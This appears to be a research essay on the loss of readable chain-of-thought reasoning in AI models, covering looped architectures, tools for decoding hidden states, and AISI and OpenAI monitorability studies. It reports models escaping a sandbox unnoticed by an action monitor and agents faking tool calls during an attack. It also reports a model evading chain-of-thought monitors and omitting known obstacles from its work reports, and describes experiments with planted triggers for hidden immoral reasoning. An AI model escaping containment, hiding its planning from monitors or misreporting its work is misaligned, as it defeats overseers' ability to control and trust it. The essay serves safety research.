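An outside experiment offers a partial check. The author of *Recurrent KV cache sharing may undermine the bounded depth* gave OpenAI models short programs to follow, along the lines of this invented example:

```
x = 5
y = 2
y = y + 3     # new y: ...
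y = x + y     # new y: ...
```

The model has to give the final value of y, which is 10. Each new value of y depends on the one before, and the comments contain dots where a person would write the current value. The author prompted Astra not to reason in text and confirmed that it had produced no reasoning tokens. The author then measured the program length at which each model succeeds half the time. Astra's was about four times Sol's and seven times GPT-4's.

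By those figures, Sol could handle programs less than twice as long as GPT-4 could (7 ÷ 4 = 1.75), although GPT-4 came out more than three years before Astra. Astra then handled programs four times as long as Sol could, an increase made in one generation. Contamination is a less likely explanation here, because anyone can make up new programs of this kind. The test covers only one narrow skill, but it agrees with AISI's result that Astra is far ahead of earlier models.

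### Did looping cause the change?

Fortune (2026) reports that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and several colleagues accused The Information of causing undue alarm and said they had limited how much looping Astra uses. Pachocki told critics that he wanted to prevent "a race into unmonitorability kicked off by confused reporting", according to TNW (2026). Other developers might feel free to abandon readable reasoning if they believed that OpenAI had done so. TNW also reports that people on both sides of the argument co-wrote the 2025 position paper on monitoring chains of thought.

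*How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* recounts that Pachocki calmed the worst fears within hours by saying that Astra's hidden serial depth was not much larger than GPT-4's. The essay also explains that looping need not remove the limit on hidden reasoning, because Astra's loops work on one token at a time and don't build up an unreadable memory over a whole task. It still describes the design as a step towards more opaque reasoning, and discusses how big that step is.

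Sebastian Raschka, who writes about how language models work, thinks the looped architecture received too much attention. Repeating layers adds hidden computation before the next token, but so does adding ordinary layers. A looped model may need to write fewer reasoning steps, and Raschka expects the same when a developer makes a model bigger, as OpenAI did between GPT-5.6 Luna and GPT-5.6 Sol.

Tomek Korbak, who led the 2025 position paper and later joined OpenAI, attributes the loss of monitorability to a jump in intelligence. He rules out direct training pressure on the chain of thought and, according to Gizmodo, "architecture changes", but Redwood Research and others think architecture may have contributed.

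Pachocki's statement about depth doesn't settle this, because it compares Astra with GPT-4, whereas the loss of monitorability is relative to Sol. To use invented numbers, suppose GPT-4 had a hidden chain of at most 100 layers, Sol 60 and Astra 110. Astra would be only slightly deeper than GPT-4 but nearly twice as deep as Sol. Sol may well be as deep as GPT-4, but Pachocki's statement is compatible with either case.

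Two models with the same depth can also differ greatly in how much of it they use, so better training could explain Astra's silent reasoning without any increase in depth. Looping might likewise help a network use the depth it has. Zhu and colleagues found that looped networks were better than ordinary ones at combining facts.

The outside experiment with short programs was partly a test of a more worrying possibility, that Astra shares memory between loops, as one version of Huginn did. If it does, each dotted comment could add a step to a hidden chain that continues from token to token, and Pachocki's limit would no longer hold over a long text. An ordinary transformer could use the dots only for parallel work.

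Astra's result is what one would expect from such a memory design, but also from a model that is just very good at mental arithmetic, and the author says that the result proves nothing by itself. Removing the comments might help distinguish these explanations. If Astra then lost much more of its advantage than its general skill would predict, the memory design would become a more likely explanation.

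### What OpenAI found in November

OpenAI returned to the question in its study of 10 November 2026, which Инк says covered models from GPT-5 to Astra. The study examined whether pretraining, architecture, reinforcement learning and data generated by other models affected no-CoT capability and controllability. Better pretraining and some architectural changes improved what models could do without writing out their reasoning. Reinforcement learning and model-generated data could increase controllability.

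The pretraining result supports Korbak's explanation. OpenAI measured pretraining by *perplexity*, which is lower the better a model predicts text. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* gives some values that Pachocki published, in the form of logarithms. GPT-4 scored about 0.91, and a later model that began to produce important new mathematics scored about 0.76. If these are natural logarithms, the typical probability that each model gave to the correct next token was

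```
GPT-4           e^(−0.91) = 0.40
later model     e^(−0.76) = 0.47
```

One reason better prediction would reduce a model's need to write out its reasoning is that people often leave out their working. A textbook may go straight from an equation to its solution, and a model can predict the solution only if it works it out in its hidden state or has memorized it. Pretraining therefore rewards silent reasoning wherever authors skipped steps. If this is the main cause, readable reasoning will become less necessary as models improve, even if no developer decides to hide it.

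But the study also found that architecture can make a difference, so it is harder to dismiss as a cause in Astra's case. Инк's account of the study links the loss of transparency to design decisions, training methods and attempts to save computation, as well as to growing capability. Korbak may still be right that Astra's particular changes had little effect, if OpenAI kept the looping to a minimum. The study's summary doesn't show how much each of the four influences contributed to Astra's decline.

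The clearest evidence would come from training two models that differ only in whether they loop, then comparing what each can do without writing out its reasoning. Only a company with OpenAI's resources could do this at Astra's scale.

OpenAI's results on reinforcement learning appear to conflict. In March, OpenAI found that the controllability of OLMo-3-7B, a small open model, fell more than tenfold as reinforcement learning progressed. Astra's controllability, however, rose during its training. The LessWrong post uses the March result to argue against OpenAI's account of Astra. If more reinforcement learning normally reduces controllability, something else must have increased Astra's.

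Both results could be right, because they concern very different kinds of training. The OLMo model was trained only on mathematics, which would not have maintained any ability to follow odd instructions. Its chains of thought may also have grown longer, which would make them harder to control. Leading models are trained on a much wider range of tasks, many of which reward following instructions carefully. That skill could carry over from a model's answers to its reasoning. Drori and colleagues found a similar effect, in which training a model's answers to look harmless can change its chain of thought.

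Model-generated data could have a similar effect if a new model learns from text in which older models follow instructions about their wording. The LessWrong post suggests that pretraining data could also have this effect, because it now probably includes many discussions of how AI companies monitor chains of thought.

Chain length can't easily explain Astra's increase, since OpenAI compared chains of similar length. Model size may explain some of it, since larger models also had slightly more control in the March study, although the effect weakened at the largest sizes. Nothing in that study suggested a jump from 16.1% to 60.9% between one model and the next, and OpenAI said in March that it didn't know why controllability was so low or whether it would stay low.

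The post also notes that Astra's monitorability fell most in tests where a model might have something to hide, such as those involving destructive actions, and takes this as a sign that capability isn't the whole explanation. But OpenAI chose many of these tests because they involve misbehaviour, and several need little written reasoning. A model that wrote less whenever it could might produce much the same pattern without trying to hide anything.

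### Newer models

AISI's December study, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), looked beyond Astra. It reports that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected. In May, AISI had predicted that they would weaken unless someone intervened.

According to 凤凰网, AISI also found that recent models are better than older ones at leaving specified content out of their reasoning, but still struggle to do so when the chain runs to tens of thousands of words. For now, monitors therefore have a better chance on long tasks than on short ones. AISI used explicit instructions in its tests, as OpenAI did in its controllability tests, and the news report includes no figures for how often models leave content out in ordinary use.

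If chains of thought become less informative, developers can still monitor what a model does, but AISI's results suggest that this is getting harder too. AISI tested whether models could break out of a simulated restricted environment while a monitor watched only their actions. In the environment with the weakest protection, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped without raising an alarm in 45% of the attempts it actually made, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. Another recent model, whose developer AISI did not name, did so in 32%.

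Mythos 5.2 refused to try in 64% of its runs and escaped unnoticed in 45% of the rest, or about 16% of all runs. AISI used a pre-release version with its safeguards switched off. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated actions.

OpenAI's next model, GPT-6.2 Astra, partly continued the trend. It did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but thezvi quotes OpenAI as saying that it was better at evading chain-of-thought monitoring in some of them. It was also more likely to leave out obstacles it knew about when it reported on its work, so a user who read only the report might think a task had gone more smoothly than it had.

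When OpenAI released the first Astra, it wrote that it would "not accept further degradation of monitoring beyond a limit" without new ways to demonstrate that a model is aligned. Gizmodo noted that OpenAI didn't explain how it would define the limit. OpenAI later released GPT-6.2 Astra, presumably because it judged the further degradation acceptable, but outsiders can't check that judgement without knowing where the limit is.

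## Can hidden reasoning be read by other means?

Anyone who runs a model can copy its hidden states, so reasoning that never becomes text still leaves a complete record, but the record consists of numbers. Researchers have built tools that turn these numbers into words or warnings, and if the tools worked well enough, an overseer might not need the written reasoning. Most tests of this idea use Coconut, which feeds its hidden state back into the network instead of writing a token, or CODI, which is similar.

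### Turning vectors back into tokens

The simplest tool is the *logit lens*. A model normally ends a forward pass by converting its top-layer vector into a probability for every token. The logit lens applies the same conversion to vectors from earlier layers. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) gives the example of the word "cat" showing up in a network's middle layers before the model outputs it.

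Dilgren and Wiegreffe (2026), in *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?*, used the logit lens on Coconut and CODI versions of two small models, GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B. In one problem, Carmen takes 10 minutes to finish a crossword and 5 to finish a sudoku, and she solves 3 crosswords and 8 sudokus. How long does she spend? Coconut gave the correct answer, 70, without writing any steps. Here are some of the numbers that ranked among the most probable tokens for its successive hidden states, with the matching steps on the right:

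```
hidden state 1    3, 10
hidden state 2    30        10 × 3 = 30
hidden state 4    5, 8
hidden state 5    40        5 × 8 = 40
hidden state 6    30
hidden state 7    70        30 + 40 = 70
```

This looks a lot like a chain of thought. To measure how often it happens, the researchers wrote a program that works backwards from the answer through a known solution, checking that the numbers for each step appear in the right order. When the models answered correctly, the program found a complete solution in 65% to 93% of cases, depending on the model. When it looked for solutions taken from other problems, it found them in only 2% to 8% of cases.

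Those figures count any number in the question as available to the model. Without that allowance, the rate was 65% for Coconut on GPT-2 but 8% to 17% for the other three models, whose hidden states mostly contained the results of steps and not the numbers that went into them. Operations such as plus and times rarely appeared, so a reader who sees 2, 2 and then 4 can't tell whether the model added or multiplied.

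Dilgren and Wiegreffe's second method helps with this, and it doesn't require a known solution. They guess a step, change one number in the question, and check whether the decoded result changes to match. For instance, if Carmen had solved 4 crosswords, the 30 should become 40. For Coconut on GPT-2, they could assemble a solution for 93% of correct answers if each step had to pass one of three such checks, and for 67% if it had to pass all three. They found solutions much less often when the answer was wrong, so a missing solution might be a useful warning.

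Dilgren and Wiegreffe ran these tests only on school mathematics. On logic puzzles, removing every latent vector barely changed the models' answers, so there was no latent reasoning worth decoding. They also warn that Coconut and CODI learn from written solutions, which may be why their hidden states resemble written steps. A model that learned latent reasoning during pretraining might be much harder to read this way.

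### Does the model use what the lens shows?

The decoded numbers are readable, but the network may not use them to reach its answer, even when they are correct intermediate results. Dilgren and Wiegreffe say that their evidence doesn't settle whether it does. Aswal, Palmeira Ferraz and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* by comparing Coconut and CODI with control models.

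Their most informative control went through Coconut's training stages with fixed, learned tokens in place of the vectors, so it couldn't feed any result back into its bottom layer. It still showed the pattern on the logic puzzles that Hao and colleagues had compared to a breadth-first search. When the researchers kept Coconut's feedback but mixed up its training stages, the pattern reversed. The pattern therefore seems to depend more on the training schedule than on the latent reasoning.

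The results on arithmetic were similar. These are the percentages of correct answers for the GPT-2 versions, before and after the researchers removed the vectors or fixed tokens:

| Model | Complete | With these positions removed |
|---|---|---|
| Coconut | 35.7 | 7.7 |
| Coconut, training stages mixed | 30.8 | 39.1 |
| CODI | 41.8 | 25.6 |
| Fixed tokens, no feedback | 26.4 | 21.4 |

Correct intermediate results appeared more often in the fixed-token model than in CODI, yet removing the fixed tokens lowered the score by only 5 points, while removing CODI's vectors lowered it by 16. Finding few correct intermediate results can also be misleading. In a Llama version of Coconut trained with mixed stages, the lens found even fewer than in a model with no such training, but the Coconut model got 51.7% of the problems right.

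Attention to latent-thought slots can be a misleading sign that the slots are doing important work. When Aswal and colleagues inserted such slots into ordinary GPT-2 without further training, the network directed a good deal of attention to them, but the lens showed almost no correct intermediate results there.

I think part of this objection matters less to an overseer than to a scientist. If the lens correctly shows that a model has worked out a password, the overseer may not care whether feedback or ordinary layers produced it. But she needs to know whether the decoded content affects what the model does next.

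Aswal and colleagues tested this more directly by running a model on one problem while inserting hidden states from another. On arithmetic, inserting all the latent vectors moved the output of the GPT-2 versions of Coconut and CODI strongly towards the other problem's answer. So the vectors can influence the answer, although this doesn't show that the answer depends on the part the lens can read. On the logic puzzles, the same insertion had no effect, and for the Llama version of Coconut it had almost none even on arithmetic.

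*Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning* (Chang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) is more optimistic and describes latent vectors as faithful, compressed versions of reasoning steps. The researchers extended their tests to models with up to 8 billion parameters and found that a linear formula could convert latent vectors into something close to the hidden states of a model writing the same steps. With the logit lens, the most probable token matched the written step 38% of the time.

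Their causal tests support a weaker claim. Removing every latent vector changed only 10.7% of the answers. Replacing the vectors with those from another problem changed 2.5%, whereas replacing a written chain of thought changed 95%. Nudging an early vector in a direction chosen to favour the correct answer changed 21.5% to 24.1% of answers. This shows that the vectors can affect the model's answers, but the other results suggest that the model usually didn't depend much on them.

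### Training a detector

An overseer may not need to reconstruct the reasoning if she only wants to know, for example, whether a model is planning to deceive someone. She can train a *probe*, a small classifier that takes a hidden state as input. The simplest probe multiplies each number in the hidden state by a learned weight, adds the results, and converts the total into a probability. A probe can detect a property that no single token expresses, but training it requires labelled examples.

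In Ramjee (2026), in *Ulterior Motives*, the examples come from a GPT-2 model trained in the same way as Coconut on short stories about moral choices. Ramjee planted two artificial markers, T and O. For questions with T, the model learned from immoral reasoning, and for the rest from moral reasoning. The model then behaved as follows:

| Markers in the question | Reasoning in training | Output after training |
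|---|---|---|
| None | Moral | 94.2% moral |
| T | Immoral | 91.7% moral |
| O | Moral | 93.8% moral |
| T and O | Immoral | 87.6% immoral |

The second row represents the case that worries people, a model that reasons immorally but gives moral answers. Ramjee trained probes to tell "T and O" from "O", where the outputs differ, then tested them on telling "T" from no marker, where nearly all the outputs are moral. A probe on the first latent vector was right 89.4% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Accuracy fell with each later vector, to 58.3% at the sixth. Ramjee suggests that the model plans the immoral act early and then suppresses it, and that monitors should therefore concentrate on the early vectors.

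But the probe may have detected the marker instead of the reasoning. In training and in testing, the question it had to flag was always the one containing T. The hidden states could carry a trace of that token, which might also fade over six steps. One could check this by giving the model two different markers for immoral reasoning, training the probe on one, and testing it on the other.

*Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?* (Ferreira, Aziz and Titov, August 2026) studied a more natural behaviour, following hints, and tested whether monitors could tell when a hint had changed a model's answer. It compared versions of Llama-3.2-1B that wrote out their reasoning, reasoned in vectors, or answered immediately. Because several of these versions rarely followed hints, the researchers first trained all of them to do so.

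The scores below are for question sets the monitors weren't trained on. Each score is the probability that a monitor rates a random case where the hint changed the answer higher than a random case where it didn't, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| What the monitor read | Mathematics | Social situations |
|---|---|---|
| Written reasoning and answer | 0.89 | 0.64 |
| CODI's vectors, decoded with the logit lens | 0.83 | 0.63 |
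| Hidden states at the answer, written reasoning | 0.91 | 0.76 |
| Hidden states at the answer, CODI | 0.87 | 0.74 |
| Hidden states at the answer, no reasoning | 0.90 | 0.88 |

Latent reasoning hurt monitoring surprisingly little in this study. On mathematics problems like those used to train the monitors, the decoded vectors were about as useful to them as written reasoning. Ferreira and colleagues conclude that the task, and how much of the model's internals a monitor can access, affect monitoring more than whether the reasoning is written.

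In mathematics, the written text helped largely because it often contradicted the model's answer when the hint had changed that answer. The written calculation led to one number and the model gave another in 79% of those cases, compared with 4% of the others. On everyday questions, a model can argue plausibly for several answers, so contradictions were rarer and the text helped a monitor less.

The bottom row of the table shows why these results don't mean that probes can replace a chain of thought. The model that didn't reason was the easiest to monitor on social situations and close to the easiest on mathematics. Since there was no reasoning to read, the probe must have been detecting something about the answer. A probe can flag the use of a hint, but only after someone has thought of hints and collected examples of models using them. A person reading a chain of thought can notice "Let's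 hack" without having looked for hacking.

Probes can also stop working on new material. On social situations, the score for SIM-CoT, a more closely supervised relative of CODI, was only 0.53. And if developers used a probe's output in training, the model might learn to evade the probe, as Baker and colleagues found with monitors that read text. Ferreira and colleagues cite research showing that models can disguise their hidden states from monitors that read them.

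### Asking another model to describe the vector

A verbaliser is a language model trained to describe hidden states in words. One kind, the *activation oracle*, answers questions about them. According to *From Correlation to Cause* (2026), developers train the oracle on hidden states from known texts so that they can check its answers. If a state came from a sentence about a lost dog, for example, they could ask which animal the text mentioned.

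In *Calibrated Reading of Latent Reasoning and Communication*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained a similar verbaliser to read the GPT-2 version of CODI. Given a hidden state and four possible answers, it picked CODI's eventual answer 76.8% of the time. Simple probes scored 53% to 65%. A reader given no hidden state scored 36%, above the 25% expected from guessing, because the options themselves contained clues. The verbaliser had 1.7 billion parameters, about 14 times as many as the model it was reading, but a small reader built for the task did almost as well with less than 1/400 of the computation.

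Predicting CODI's answer falls far short of explaining how CODI reached it. *Natural language autoencoders* aim to describe whatever a hidden state contains, without a set question. Kantamneni, kitft and colleagues introduced them in May 2026 in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. One language model describes the hidden state in words, and a second tries to rebuild the original numbers from that description alone. According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders*, the two are trained together and scored on how closely the rebuilt state matches the original. Nobody has to supply correct descriptions, and the text may mention things the researchers hadn't thought to ask about.

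In one test, automated investigators had to identify what was wrong with a deliberately misaligned model. Those with access to these descriptions did better than those using other methods, and could succeed without seeing the model's training data.

The descriptions also contain false claims, and the training method helps explain why. If a hidden state comes from a letter about a hospital in Leeds but the description places the hospital in Manchester, the second model may still rebuild the numbers almost perfectly, so training barely penalizes the error. A false detail might even improve the reconstruction if the two models have come to use it as a kind of code. *From Correlation to Cause* reports that the rate of verifiably false claims doesn't fall with training.

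In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Chen (2026) found that with more training, the descriptions became better for predicting a model's behaviour but also included more unsupported details. Chen's modified training method kept most of the benefit and slowed the growth of these errors. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) also reduced false claims and extended the method to use several layers and positions at once, but found that long training could make the descriptions worse for some kinds of audit. One of their tests was whether a hint had misled a model, which is something an overseer would want to know about latent reasoning.

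More supervision doesn't guarantee a useful description either. SIM-CoT trains a decoder to recover a written reasoning step from each latent vector. On the everyday questions in Ferreira and colleagues' study, the decoder produced uninformative sentences beginning with "People", regardless of the vector.

### What the model reads back

When a model writes that Carmen spent 30 minutes on crosswords, the token "30" goes back into the network, and later steps can use it. If the model writes 40 by mistake, it may well get the wrong total. But if a verbaliser outputs 40 when the hidden state represents 30, the model still uses 30 and can reach the correct total of 70. The description would mislead its reader about the model, and the model's performance wouldn't reveal the error.

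Reinforcement learning for correct answers therefore puts some pressure on a model to write steps it can use, but no such pressure on a description made for an observer. Even so, models sometimes ignore their own text, as in the earlier triangle example. But an overseer can edit a written step and see what happens, whereas editing a verbaliser's description doesn't affect the model unless someone converts the edited text back into a hidden state and inserts it.

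Researchers could remove much of this difference by making the model itself depend on the decoded version. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* comes close to doing this with a model of 26 billion parameters. Between rounds of refinement, DiffusionGemma passes on the draft text and a vector for each position. This vector is an average of the vectors for all the tokens the model is considering there, weighted by their probabilities.

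The researchers cut each vector down to its most probable tokens and removed the differences among the rest. Keeping either the top eight tokens or those with a probability above 3% preserved performance on coding, mathematics and science tests. So the model could work just as well from a short list that a person can read. With the 3% cutoff, more than 85% of the listed tokens matched or resembled words at or near the same position in the finished text, even in the earliest rounds.

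If these lists count as readable, DiffusionGemma's opaque serial depth falls from 28.6 times that of the ordinary Gemma model to 1.1 times. The model still worked after the researchers removed most of the other information, which is a much better reason to trust the decoded text than finding familiar numbers in a vector.

Reading only the final text could still miss a step in a model's reasoning. In one test, DiffusionGemma had to continue a number sequence and replace certain 3s with the word "Gold". It first wrote a 3, used it to calculate the following numbers, and then replaced it. The calculation needed the 3, but it appeared only in the intermediate drafts.

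Looped models might also keep their intermediate states close to words. Huginn was trained with a varying number of loops, and Ouro can stop after any of its loops, so the output layers must be able to turn the state into a sensible token after different numbers of loops. Chang and colleagues describe a related pressure in models that use the same vectors to read and write tokens. If such a model feeds back a state that is already close to a token's vector, the result is much like writing that token and reading it again.

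This argument is reasonable, but an intermediate state can be close to the next word without showing the reasoning behind it. If a looped model is about to write "the", every loop might decode as "the" while the network works out something else. The earlier study of Huginn found little sign of orderly intermediate results in its loops. The two models also differ in that DiffusionGemma's vectors are built from token vectors by design, whereas Huginn passes on its whole hidden state.

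*Beyond the Training Horizon* (2026) applies the logit lens after each pass of a looped model and also changes the hidden states to test whether they affect later computation. Researchers could also repeat the DiffusionGemma experiment on a looped model by reducing the state passed between loops to a few probable tokens. If performance stayed about the same, an overseer could read those tokens with some confidence. If it dropped sharply, the loops would probably be carrying information that the tokens don't show.

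Findings from small models might not hold for large ones. Most of the Coconut and CODI experiments used GPT-2, which has 124 million parameters, or a Llama model with about a billion, with around six latent vectors for grade-school problems. Such short calculations leave little room for unfamiliar methods. The DiffusionGemma researchers warn that their result depends on that model's design and training, and that extensive reinforcement learning for correct answers could make hidden states much harder to read.

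## Would a shift to latent reasoning be a new break, and can it be avoided?

If models stopped writing out their reasoning, monitors that read it would no longer work. How much this mattered would depend on which other safety methods were ready by then. The shift would be an *unfavourable discontinuity* if it made existing safety methods fail faster than replacements arrived.

Suppose a monitor that reads chains of thought catches 80% of sabotage attempts today, while tools that read hidden states catch 30% and improve by ten points a year. The text might become ten points less useful each year, or a new design might make it nearly worthless within one year. With these invented numbers, the better of the two methods would catch these percentages:

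```
                 now   year 1   year 2   year 3   year 4
slow decline      80       70       60       60       70
sudden loss       80       40       50       60       70
```

In the first year, overseers miss 60% of the attempts after a sudden loss, compared with 30% during a slow decline. From the third year on there is no difference, because the new tools have taken over in both cases.

### Comparison with the first break

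The move from symbols to neural networks is the obvious precedent.

| | Symbols to networks | Text to latent reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| What people lose | An exact record of the rules a program used | Readable text that omits some of the reasoning |
| Who relies on it | Users and maintainers of expert systems | Developers, outside evaluators, incident investigators |
| Speed | Decades | Possibly one model generation |
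| Reversibility | Low | Higher at first |
| Substitutes | Testing, mostly on narrow tasks | Monitoring actions, early tools for reading hidden states |

The shift away from symbolic AI took away a more complete record of reasoning than a shift to latent reasoning would. MYCIN listed every rule it tried, whereas a chain of thought may leave out the hint that decided the answer.

But people depend on chains of thought for protection against harmful behavior by the AI itself, which nobody needed from MYCIN's history tree. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, reading their reasoning was one of the only ways to work out what had happened, according to Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, a think tank (Kahn, 2026, *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model*). OpenAI has also said that its chain-of-thought monitor would probably have caught the attack if it had been running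 (Davies and Bearman, 2026, *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*).

Networks displaced symbolic programs over decades, one field at a time. A developer can change a model's architecture between one release and the next.

Going back to text would be easier at first than going back to symbols, which would have meant giving up abilities that nobody knew how to write as rules. Text-based reasoning models already work well, and a developer could run a looped model with fewer loops. Going back would get harder once customers relied on abilities that hidden reasoning had made possible. New models also learn partly from the output of old ones, so they could pick up behaviors from a deep model even after its developer had retired it.

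Many early neural networks did narrow jobs such as reading handwriting, and testing them on a lot of examples was often enough. Testing is less reliable for an agent that can recognise a test, and the tools for reading hidden states have mostly worked on small models and short problems. Losing the written reasoning is therefore more likely to be a break for the worse than losing the symbols was, even though the text is a poorer record of a system's reasoning than the symbols were.

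### Why it could happen quickly

Ordinary scaling hardly changes how much a model can do between one written token and the next. Redwood Research found that the depth of open-weight models has grown little in recent years, because developers have added computation by letting models write more. A design that feeds its hidden state back could be hundreds of times as deep as these models. Looping is a milder change, but Redwood estimates that even doubling a model's depth this way would add as much depth as years of ordinary scaling.

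That makes one of OpenAI's reassurances less comforting. The newsletter Understanding AI quotes Jakub Pachocki saying that the depth of OpenAI's current leading models, including Astra, is "within a factor of two of GPT-4". A factor of two is tiny compared with the increase latent designs could bring, and Redwood says a doubling would otherwise take years.

Ryan Greenblatt worries that OpenAI could easily raise the number of loops later. To make an ordinary model deeper, a developer has to add layers, which makes training slower and more expensive. With a looped model, the developer can do most of the training with a few loops and then raise the number. Geiping and colleagues rarely used as many as 64 loops when they trained Huginn, yet the finished model could make use of 64. Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether Astra would benefit from more loops than OpenAI allows.

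Other companies might go further than OpenAI. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood was among those who feared that Astra had set off a race towards more and more recurrent models. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs the AI Futures Project, wrote to Pachocki that even if OpenAI stops here, others might not. Kahn describes two commercial reasons to go further. Hidden reasoning is harder for a rival to copy by training on a model's output, and looped models can reportedly match ordinary ones with 50% to 90% less computing power. That range is hard to reconcile with Huginn, which needed about as much training computation as an ordinary model nine times its size, so the saving for a leading model is uncertain.

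A sudden shift would also undermine developers' existing *safety cases*, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use. A safety case that includes the claim that a monitor would detect any long plan in the model's reasoning fails once the model no longer needs to write long plans down. The company might not notice, because the monitor would keep running and raise fewer alarms.

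### How deep is too deep?

Fabien Roger, an AI safety researcher, proposed that an AI no longer relies mainly on text if it can do more than 100,000 serial operations without writing anything. By his count, one forward pass of GPT-3 takes about 400 serial operations, so a model could make 250 such passes without writing anything before it reached the limit.

Roger's figure can't be compared directly with the opaque serial depths given earlier. GPT-3 has 96 layers, so he counts only about four operations per layer and treats a sum over thousands of numbers as a single step. Redwood's formula counts each round of such a sum, which gives GPT-3 a depth of 84 per layer:

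```
Roger's count         400 per pass       × 250 passes = 100,000
Redwood's formula     96 × 84 = 8,064    × 250 passes = about 2,000,000
```

Roger's threshold is therefore very permissive. In the earlier example of a 32-layer network that runs 32 times, each token passes through 1,024 layers. That is only about 4,000 operations by his count, so the model would still be classed as reasoning mainly in text.

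Geoffrey Irving, another safety researcher, thinks this is a bad definition of neuralese and would start worrying at "100s or the like". He presumably means layers, since current models already perform more than a hundred operations per token. By his standard, the same looped network would be a concern.

Some experiments with open-weight models support Irving. They suggest that a model with 1.3 times as many layers can solve problems that take a person twice as long, without writing out its reasoning. Doubling the layers would then let it solve problems that take a person about six times as long. The researchers aren't confident in the exact figure, and repeating the same layers probably helps less than adding new ones.

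Being able to solve longer problems silently doesn't make a model equally good at avoiding detection. In the SHADE-Arena test, a model tries to complete a secret second task while a monitor watches. Joey Yudelson roughly estimated that a model would need six to eight times as many layers to double its ability to evade the monitor. If both figures are right, doubling a model's evasion would take more than a hundredfold increase in silent reasoning.

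However, a model might need to plan only part of an escape silently. During the Hugging Face incident, agents learned to fake tool calls, the requests an agent sends to run a command or open a file. A model that thought of this trick without writing it down could do the rest of its planning inside a fake call, where a monitor might not look. The incident doesn't show that the agents could have got past a monitor, since OpenAI wasn't monitoring their reasoning. Korbak has said the company mistakenly thought its sandbox was good enough.

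### What experts told AISI

In May 2026, Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues at the UK's AISI published *Loss of Oversight*, which draws on interviews with 25 experts from leading AI developers, government, charities and universities. It identifies more than twenty ways oversight could get worse and concludes that current methods rest on foundations "likely to erode, absent effective intervention".

Several of these don't involve looping. Agents currently keep their notes in text and send each other text messages. If developers let them store vectors instead, an agent could continue its hidden reasoning from one session to the next, or pass it to another agent. Developers might also let a model learn by updating its weights while in use. Overseers who tested the model in January might then have a somewhat different one in March, with no notes explaining the change.

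The researchers rated the likelihood and severity of each pathway in the period before AI fully automates AI research. "Likely" means a 55–75% chance that the problem becomes as severe as they say. The top severity rating is for a pathway that would substantially compromise a source of oversight and leave no clear fallback. This is close to the definition of an unfavourable discontinuity.

The experts disagreed about whether latent reasoning will replace written reasoning. UK AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* says that if it did, one of the strongest current sources of oversight would disappear. The experts also disagreed about whether monitoring and restricting what models do would be enough to prevent harm. Anyone who thinks those measures would be enough has much less reason to fear losing written reasoning.

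When announcing the report, Taylor gave the more personal view that people can usually catch today's AIs deliberately doing something bad, but that researchers may be "playing on easy-mode" compared with what comes next.

### Reasons to doubt a sudden break

Models may not leave language as readily as the depth figures suggest. Reinforcement learning tends to keep them close to the human writing they start from, and even Coconut had to learn from written steps first. Davies and Bearman note that nobody has confirmed that any leading model bypasses text altogether. Google DeepMind says Gemini 4 Argon is harder to monitor than earlier models but that its reasoning remains "legible, informative, and free of spontaneous obfuscation".

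Large looped models have also used few loops so far. Huginn, with 3.5 billion parameters, used an average of 32 loops, while Loopie, with 20 billion, uses two. This may be because more loops aren't worth the extra compute at that size. But researchers haven't published a direct test at the scale of the leading models, which are far larger than Loopie.

A latent design doesn't always make a model much less transparent. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* concludes that the model keeps most of the transparency of an ordinary chain of thought, though the researchers don't assume that future latent models will too.

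Pachocki expects monitoring to get harder for reasons unrelated to architecture. If he is right, reasoning traces will gradually become less informative as models improve, and overseers will have some time to adapt. But this would weaken the case for banning latent designs, because companies that obeyed the ban could lose readable reasoning anyway.

Keeping readable traces and being more sceptical of them would be safer than losing them. Some critics think the loss might not be so bad, because traces give developers false comfort and people who couldn't read a model's reasoning would be more realistic about the risks. AISI's finding that a monitor missed more violations after reading the agent's reasoning gives this argument some support. But it assumes that developers would respond to the loss by slowing down or adding safeguards. A company under pressure to release a model might instead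 go ahead with less evidence.

Astra looks more like a decline in readability than a break, since it still writes out its reasoning for hard tasks and monitors can use much of it. Given current tools, a leading model that stored its thoughts as vectors for hours at a time would probably be a break. A slow decline could also end badly if the replacements for written reasoning improve even more slowly.

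Korbak and colleagues present readable reasoning as a medium-term safety measure that may not work for a superintelligent system, even one that still reasons in English. In the meantime, it would let researchers study capable models and practise other safety methods while mistakes are easier to notice.

### Publishing the numbers

The mildest remedy is for companies to publish what they know. Opaque serial depth is a good measure to publish because a company can know it before training starts. Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026) proposes that companies share evidence of how architecture and training affect monitoring.

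Pachocki's comparison with GPT-4 left open how much deeper OpenAI had made its newest model. Public depth figures for Sol and Astra would have settled that. Redwood Research considers the greatest depth a company actually uses the most important figure, but suggests that the greatest depth at which the model still performs well would also be informative. For a looped model, the second figure would show how far the company could increase the number of loops without retraining, a possibility that worries Greenblatt.

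Davies and Bearman considered 21 measures and recommended five. A company would give qualified outsiders access to a model's raw reasoning and to relevant details of its architecture. It would also report how readable and faithful the reasoning is, how much harmful behaviour its monitors miss, and how much the reasoning helps a monitor that can already see the model's actions. By mid-October 2026, none of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had reported all five, but each of the five had been reported by at least one of them.

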